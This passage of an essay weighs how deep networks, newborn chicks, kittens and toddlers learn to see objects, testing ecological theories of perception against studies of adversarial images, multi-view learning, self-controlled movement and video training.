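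These failures are more convincing than the successes because Biscione and colleagues reported whichever layer of each network showed the largest effect, a choice that favors finding effects. The networks also had trouble with drawings, whereas the child in Hochberg and Brooks's experiment named line drawings after learning words only from toys and real objects. Several networks can now arrange an animal's parts correctly, but this does not mean they represent relations between parts as people do.

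### Changes too small to see

Bowers and colleagues' most dramatic example was adversarial images, which are designed to make networks fail. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues published patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network assigned to familiar categories with over 99 per cent confidence. Others are ordinary photographs with a change that people hardly notice but that makes a network misclassify them.

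Many tiny changes can together have this effect. Suppose a network had only one layer, and each of its 150,528 inputs had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 to the "dog" unit. Someone who knew the weights could raise or lower each input by one level out of 255, whichever favoured "dog". The picture would look the same, but the score for "dog" would rise by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. In the earlier example, that would raise the probability of a dog from 0.27 to 0.99. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers use the same calculus as training does, to change the pixels instead of the weights.

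This is a failure of Hadamard's third condition, that a small change in the data should change the solution only slightly. The images may contain enough information to name the object, and the network may usually name it correctly, yet a small change to the image can make it fail. These examples are old and do not show how easily the strongest networks of 2026 can be fooled. Engineers can make networks more robust by training them on adversarial images, but Kim and colleagues found that this did not improve the use of either shape or texture in their test. Robustness to tiny changes is therefore not the same as seeing objects as people do.

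### The same object from another side

Networks trained on single photographs have more trouble recognising an unfamiliar object from a new angle. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested this in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, using three pictures at a time. Two showed the same object from different viewpoints, and the task was to pick out the third, which showed a different object. The objects included chairs, tables and abstract shapes with no names.

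More than 300 people averaged 78.9 and the large version of DINOv2 averaged 28.5 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. With three pictures to choose from, this means people were right about 86 per cent of the time and the network about 52 per cent. Bonnen and colleagues treated the picture whose output was least like the other two as the network's answer. A trained final layer might have extracted more information from the outputs, so the result does not prove that they lacked the information needed for the task.

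The people also saw only still pictures, so they could not have used motion during the test. They must have relied on something they already had, whether knowledge about solid objects or a visual system tuned by years of moving among them. An older result favoured explicit inference. In 2017, Goker Erdogan and Robert Jacobs compared models with people's judgements of which unfamiliar solid shapes were most alike. A Bayesian model agreed with people 87 per cent of the time and the best network 64 per cent, where chance was 50.

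### From accuracy to mechanism

The replies to Bowers and colleagues mostly defended networks as a research method. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued in 2023 that understanding human vision requires models that can take real images as input, together with a common way of evaluating them. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the rest. The anagram results support Golan's point, since networks with similar designs can behave very differently after different training.

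Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish a tool, which helps scientists find something out, from a model, which expresses a theory of how something works. As a tool, a network can prove that a mapping exists from a particular set of images to a set of labels. If SigLIP correctly labels both animals in 56 pairs, the images contain enough information to do so, regardless of how earlier networks performed. A network's failure proves much less, because a better one may succeed with the same pixels. Better networks can therefore raise the estimate of how much information a still image contains, which favors Gibson's view that visual information is sufficient for perception.

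The mapping still falls short of specification in Warren's sense, because a network that is right 99 times in 100 may be using a pattern that is merely very reliable. Photographs that people chose to take are also a poor sample of the light reaching an animal in its niche, so a mapping that works for the photographs may not work for that light.

Accuracy also does not show how animals see. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP correctly name about the same proportion of ordinary photographs, yet they clearly use different information. Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. Even if a network made every mistake that people make, we would not know whether the network or people were drawing inferences.

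In *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, Faries and Raja describe networks as devices for approximating functions, which one can also interpret as making inferences. They argue that researchers lack a theory of what information the networks could be using. They recommend, roughly, narrowing the search by looking inside networks for the ecological variables that Gibson's followers have found in light. But the paper's main examples are the outward flow that marks a walker's heading and the rate at which an approaching object expands, and a single photograph contains neither.

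## What changes when learners have motion, many views and a body

Video gives a network the optic flow that a photograph lacks. Researchers often call such data "embodied", but the word covers several differences between a collection of photographs and an animal's experience. When a toddler picks up a cup, the images that reach the toddler's eyes change smoothly, because the cup moves continuously and remains the same object. The images show the cup from several sides, and the toddler decides when to turn it. The toddler's small hands can grip this cup but not a bucket.

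A learner can have some of these advantages without the others. A film of a street is continuous, but its viewers cannot choose where the camera goes. Photographs from all around a statue give many views without the continuous change between them. A guard who steers a security camera controls what it shows, but the camera has no body that could fit through a door.

Warren's theory implies that motion, many views and a body should matter more for some tasks than for others. If a still image already specifies a property, motion cannot add information about it, although it may help a learner find the relevant pattern. If two scenes produce the same still image but different optic flow, a network cannot learn to tell which scene a single photograph shows, so motion should help a great deal. Whether a gap is passable depends on the width of whoever wants to pass, so a learner needs a body, or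 at least its measurements, to judge this.

### Images in order

A clean test of continuity changes only how an object's images follow one another. Newly hatched chicks suit such tests because they can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber whose only object is a virtual one on a screen. Chicks become attached to the object they grow up with, so when two objects appear on opposite screens, a chick probably recognises the one it stays near.

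Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, describe an experiment with 35 of these chicks. In the first week, each chick saw an object turn back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, that object appeared in 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, opposite an unfamiliar object. The chicks recognised the familiar object from the new angles, even when the unfamiliar object's image was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen in the first week.

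Chicks seem to need smooth motion to learn to recognize objects. In *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, Wood (2016) raised some chicks with objects that moved smoothly and others with objects that did not. Recognition developed in the first group and was impaired in the second. According to Pandey and colleagues, chicks that see an object move too fast form a memory of it that is distorted in the direction of the motion.

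A related finding, that chicks prefer slowly turning objects, has not held up as well. In *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, Lemaire (2020) found that chicks showed no preference when the objects were blue cubes, and strongly preferred the faster object when the shapes were like those in the original study. This does not contradict Wood's result, because Lemaire tested what chicks like to approach, which may differ from what helps them learn.

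Smooth motion is not enough for recognition either. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, even when the drawn object turned to show all its sides. Ullman's theorem applies to the corners of a turning line drawing as well as to those of a solid block, so the chicks had information about shape available but did not use it. The child in Hochberg and Brooks's study could name line drawings, but had already spent 19 months among real surfaces.

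Pandey and colleagues then gave artificial networks much the same experience. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a virtual camera around it and recorded 10,000 pictures for each of the four ways they had raised the chicks. Five kinds of network learned from these pictures without labels. They then used labels to train a final layer to tell the chick's object from the unfamiliar one in 11 ranges of viewpoint, and tested it on the twelfth. The networks scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

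All five networks treated each picture separately, so the order of the pictures did not affect their training. Another kind of network learned from the order. Its training program compares the network's output for one picture with its outputs for a neighbour, taken within the next third of a second, and for pictures from other times, and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score is 2 for the neighbour and 1 for each of two other pictures, turning the scores into probabilities, as in training with labels, gives the neighbour e²/(e² + 2e), or 0.58, and an error of −ln(0.58), or about 0.55. Training reduces the error by making the outputs for neighbouring pictures more alike and the outputs for pictures from different times less alike. A small network of this kind scored 52.5 per cent before training and 77.2 per cent after.

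This method works because of an ecological constraint: whatever is in view now was usually in view a third of a second ago. But order was not essential for the networks, since the best one that learned from separate pictures scored 88.9 per cent. Many still-image methods use altered copies of each picture in place of continuity. Chicks don't have such copies to learn from, which may be why they need smooth motion.

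The networks probably learned less from the chamber than their scores suggest. Untrained networks with 10 to 34 layers scored between 60 and 76 per cent, because their design suits images and the final layer learned from labelled examples. The chicks had no labels and had seen their object from only one range of viewpoints. When the final layer also learned from a single range, the networks scored lower, but still above chance.

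Pandey and colleagues argue that visual development could be a blind process of fitting to whatever the environment provides. Another study of chicks makes that harder to believe. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), as summarised in the forum post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, describes chicks raised in a virtual world where hidden objects did not stay where they had gone. The chicks saw thousands of such examples and none to the contrary, yet still behaved as if objects persist when out of sight. A learner that only fitted its surroundings should have come to expect the opposite, so chicks seem to hatch with a bias towards expecting objects to persist.

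### Several views of one scene

The networks that learned from separate pictures in the chamber had many views of one object, which may explain why they did so well. Bonnen and colleagues tested the value of several views more directly with a network called VGGT. It trained on sets of photographs taken from different places in the same scene. For each set, it had to work out where the camera had been and how far away everything was. It had no built-in geometry or concept of objects.

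On the odd-one-out task, DINOv2, which was trained on separate photographs, had scored 28.5 and people had scored 78.9. VGGT scored 83.0 without training on the task, though its lead over people could be due to chance. For every pixel, VGGT estimates a distance and how reliable that estimate is. The estimated reliability tends to be high when VGGT can match the pixel to the same place in another picture. Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures through VGGT in pairs and chose the picture whose pairings gave the lowest reliability as the odd one out.

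The trials that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people. People were right 63 per cent of the time on trials where the network's confidence was lowest and 92.5 per cent of the time where it was highest. They took up to a second longer on trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may only mean that some trials are hard for any method, since people look back and forth between the pictures and VGGT does not.

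Training on several views is only one possible cause of the large gap between 28.5 and 83.0. VGGT contains DINOv2 as its first stage and adds 24 more layers, so it is bigger and has had more training. It also learned from measured distances and exact camera positions, which no child receives. In the test, DINOv2 described each picture separately and the researchers compared the descriptions, while VGGT could compare the pictures themselves. Two views of a rigid object have to fit together in ways that views of two different objects usually do not.

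Three other networks trained on several views did worse than people, so this kind of training does not guarantee human-level performance. A fairer baseline would be a network of VGGT's size that learned to estimate distances from single photographs of the same scenes. If it did nearly as well as VGGT, the measured distances would explain most of VGGT's success.

Even so, VGGT never chose a viewpoint or touched anything. A learner evidently does not need to act to see the shapes of unfamiliar objects as accurately as people do.

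### Who controls the movement

The most famous evidence that learners must act comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten of each pair walked around in a harness while the other rode in a small gondola. Bars and chains moved the gondola whenever the first kitten moved, so both kittens had roughly the same optic flow. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a floor just beneath one half and far below the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the sides apart.

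*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews a later experiment in which Held and Hein's group raised kittens that used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens passed the cliff test with only the walking eye open but failed it with only the riding eye open. Timidity or a general inability to move by sight therefore could not explain the failure. Boredom could still explain it, if the kittens paid less attention during the rides.

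Richard Walk, who helped invent the visual cliff, tested that explanation with colleagues in 1988. Their kittens could not walk around either. Some watched toy cars racing on a track, and others could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had similar light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Kittens therefore do not need to walk to learn this distinction. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that all these kittens could still move their eyes and heads, so none was completely passive.

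Froese and Ortiz-Garin describe another reading of the original result: the kittens in the gondola may have seen depth but not learned to use it to guide their paws. The cliff test cannot distinguish between the two readings because it measures only where a kitten steps.

Supporters of ecological psychology often cite the carousel experiment, but its original conclusion contradicts James Gibson. He thought that movement reveals patterns in the light, which an animal can pick up whether it moves itself or is moved. He wrote of the experiments on adapting to distorted vision that "passive movements should be sufficient". His wife, the developmental psychologist Eleanor Gibson, disagreed and considered self-produced movement critical for learning affordances. Walk's results with kittens are closer to what James Gibson expected.

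Experiments with adults suggest that controlling their own movement can sometimes affect what people see, even when the light reaching their eyes is the same. The same optic flow can come from different scenes. If someone's head moves sideways at 20 cm per second and a point's direction changes by 0.1 radians per second, the point could be 2 m away and stationary, or 1 m away and moving in the same direction as the head at 10 cm per second. Mark Wexler showed people ambiguous optic flow while they moved their own heads, while an experimenter moved them, or while they moved their wheelchairs by hand. People perceived the same flow differently depending on how they moved, and Wexler concluded that the details of the command to the muscles matter. Bermejo and colleagues note that an ecological theorist could count the command as part of the information, as Warren does with the signals from a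 bee's neck.

It is hard to remove an animal's control over what it sees without removing something else. In one experiment that Froese and Ortiz-Garin discuss, two mice ran on large balls in front of screens, and one mouse's steps controlled both screens and both balls. The other mouse could still step in its own way, so what it saw had no regular relation to what it did. Its visual cortex developed abnormally, which either the lack of control or the lack of regularity could explain.

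Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to avoid this problem by using touch. They blindfolded 35 pairs of people and gave each person a handheld device that vibrated according to how far away an object was. A bar joined the two devices, so when one person moved, the other's hand moved too and received the same vibrations. Participants had to say which of two objects, 5 cm and 8 cm wide, was wider. The experiment gave no evidence that the people who controlled the movement judged better. Several participants said they had used strategies that did not rely on perceiving space, so the experiment is only a weak test of whether control changes perception.

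Control may matter mainly because it produces better views. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 38 toddlers who each wore a camera and an eye tracker while playing with a parent and 24 toys for about 15 minutes. They made three sets of images by cutting a square from each video frame, centred on the point where the toddler was looking, on the middle of the frame or on a random point. They then trained networks of the same design on each set to produce similar outputs for neighbouring moments. The table shows how often a final layer, trained with labels, named the toy correctly.

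| Centre of the square | Square 14 degrees wide | Square about 52 degrees wide |
|---|---|---|
| Where the toddler looked | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Middle of the frame | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Random | 73.6% | 58.9% |

Views centered on the toddler's gaze improved accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over views centered on the middle of the frame, because toddlers already point their heads at what interests them. Random views were much worse. The networks did not control what they saw, so these results show that a passive learner can benefit from views that an active learner chose.

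Yu and colleagues also found that the networks learned slightly more from toddlers' views than from their parents' views, apparently because toddlers look at one toy for longer. A learner that treats two moments 1.5 seconds apart as showing the same thing would be right 75 per cent of the time if every look at a toy lasted 6 seconds, but only 50 per cent of the time if looks lasted 3 seconds. Consistent with this, the networks learned best from toddlers' views when the gap was about 1.5 seconds, while lengthening the gap only made learning from the parents' views worse.

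Letting a machine control its own movement does not guarantee good views. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), artificial agents moved around virtual copies of the chicks' chambers, with a built-in reward for exploring. Like chicks, they came to prefer the object they grew up with, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. Passive networks had done better in a similar chamber, though a final layer trained with labels helped them. The agents' failure may therefore reflect how they learned or how the researchers tested them, and does not show that control is useless.

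### What a body adds

An infant who learns to walk acquires a new set of affordances. Karen Adolph found that babies who learned to avoid a risky drop as crawlers do not automatically avoid it when they start to walk. They have to learn again what each surface allows them to do. An ecological theorist would expect this if babies learn what a surface affords for a particular way of moving. It is harder to explain if they infer danger from a general belief about drops. But standing up also raises the eyes, which changes the view. A backpack would separate the effects of body and light more clearly, because it changes the body while leaving the view much the same.

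John Rieser and colleagues had people walk on a treadmill while a tractor towed it, so that their walking speed did not match the optic flow. If someone walks at 1.5 m per second while the tractor moves at 1 m per second, each step seems to carry them two-thirds as far as usual. Someone who adjusted completely to this would later walk 12 m when trying to reach a target 8 m away with their eyes shut. People did adjust, and neither the walking nor the flow alone could explain it. They had learned the relation between the two, which exists only for a perceiver that walks.

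The body's skills may also have to develop in a certain order. Hein later reported that kittens cannot learn to guide a paw by sight until they can guide their walking by sight.

Results from V-JEPA 2, a video network, suggest that a machine can learn much of what it needs from watching before it has a body. The network was trained to predict its own description of the hidden parts of a video clip from the visible parts. According to *World Models* (2026), it learned from more than a million hours of internet video, or about 114 years of continuous viewing. Its developers then trained a version on fewer than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict the effects of the arm's movements. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could plan how to grasp and move objects in places where it had not been trained, if people supplied intermediate goals.

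This fits the reading that the kittens in the gondola could see depth but did not know how to act on it. V-JEPA 2 first learned from video of movements it did not control, and then needed relatively little further training to connect visual input with what a robot arm could do. The analogy is loose, since V-JEPA 2's million hours of video is over a hundred times what a two-year-old has seen. It also leaves open whether V-JEPA 2 perceives affordances in Gibson's sense or predicts the results of several possible movements and chooses one, which sounds much more like Helmholtz.

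Some psychologists think this order, watching first and acting later, is backwards. Rothkopf, Bremmer and colleagues (2023) wrote *Models of vision need some action* in reply to Bowers and colleagues' list of ways in which image-trained networks fail, and called the neglect of action a more fundamental problem than any on the list. Slagter (2023), in *Perceptual learning in humans*, blamed the failures on passive training. On this account, networks may rely on texture because they have never had to handle an object, a task in which overall shape matters. Slagter also compared image-trained networks to the kittens in the gondola, since neither perceives depth.

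Slagter's explanation is plausible, but later networks count against it. VGGT learned to estimate depth without acting, although its training included measured distances. Networks trained with captions have become much better at arranging an animal's parts without handling anything. In 2025, Zejin Lu and colleagues trained networks on still images that began blurred and pale and gradually grew sharper and more colourful, as a baby's vision does. Although these networks had no body, they relied far more on shape than ordinary ones did.

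The argument for action is stronger where acting creates the information. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) repeats an old suggestion that an object is whatever comes with your hand when you grab something and pull. Two touching blocks may look exactly the same whether or not they are glued together. Pulling on one shows anyone watching whether they are glued, so even here the learner need not be the one who pulls. But a learner with hands can pull whenever it is unsure, while a passive one has to wait for someone else to pull.

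### Photographs against video

If the ecological prediction is right, video should have little advantage for naming common objects, because photographs usually contain enough information for that. Results from studies with head-mounted cameras fit this prediction. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes the SAYCam recordings, which come from three young children who wore a camera for about two hours a week. The 194 hours from one child contain about 21 million frames, roughly 16 times as many pictures as the ImageNet training set.

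In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported that networks trained on about 200 hours of one child's recordings performed about 70 per cent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from the same child, paired with the words that adults were saying. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This shows that a learner can start connecting words with things without millions of tidy photographs. But networks learned more about naming objects from ImageNet's photographs, which people chose and sorted, than from a far greater number of frames from a child's life.

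Head-camera studies are also a poor test of motion, because Vong's network processed one frame at a time. The frames differed from ImageNet's pictures in what they showed and how often, but they gave the network no more continuity. Pandey and colleagues found that even a difference in content can matter surprisingly little. When they replaced pictures from the chicks' bare chamber with the same number from cameras that adults wore in daily life, some networks recognised the chicks' objects better, some worse and some about as well.

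Recognising an action can depend on the order of the frames. A film of someone opening a drawer contains the same frames as a film of someone closing it, in reverse, so a network that ignores their order cannot tell the two apart, however many photographs it has learned from. V-JEPA 2 named the action correctly 77.3 per cent of the time on Something-Something v2, a large test that includes many actions of this kind. It was less accurate at predicting what someone in a kitchen would do next, because the light does not yet specify an action that has not begun. The right action was among its top five predictions about 40 per cent of the time.

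Together, the two tasks broadly support the prediction, but they don't measure how much continuity contributes, because V-JEPA 2 also differs from a network trained on photographs in its objective and amount of data. That contribution is even harder to isolate in its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. According to *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 changed the training objective, the way the network takes in images and video, and the scale of training all at once, so any improvement could come from any of these changes.

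A better comparison would keep the objective the same. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) does this by pairing image and video versions of the same methods. In one pair, both networks predict their own descriptions of hidden regions, but one learns from single images and the other from clips. Researchers still have to decide what counts as an equal amount of data. A clip of 16 frames has 16 times as many pixels as one image, but most of them repeat the previous frame. If both networks train on the same number of frames, the image network gets far more variety, whereas if they train on the same number of different scenes, the video network processes far more pixels. The prediction would pass a demanding test if video still helped with opening and closing drawers under both ways of counting, and made little difference to naming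 the drawer.
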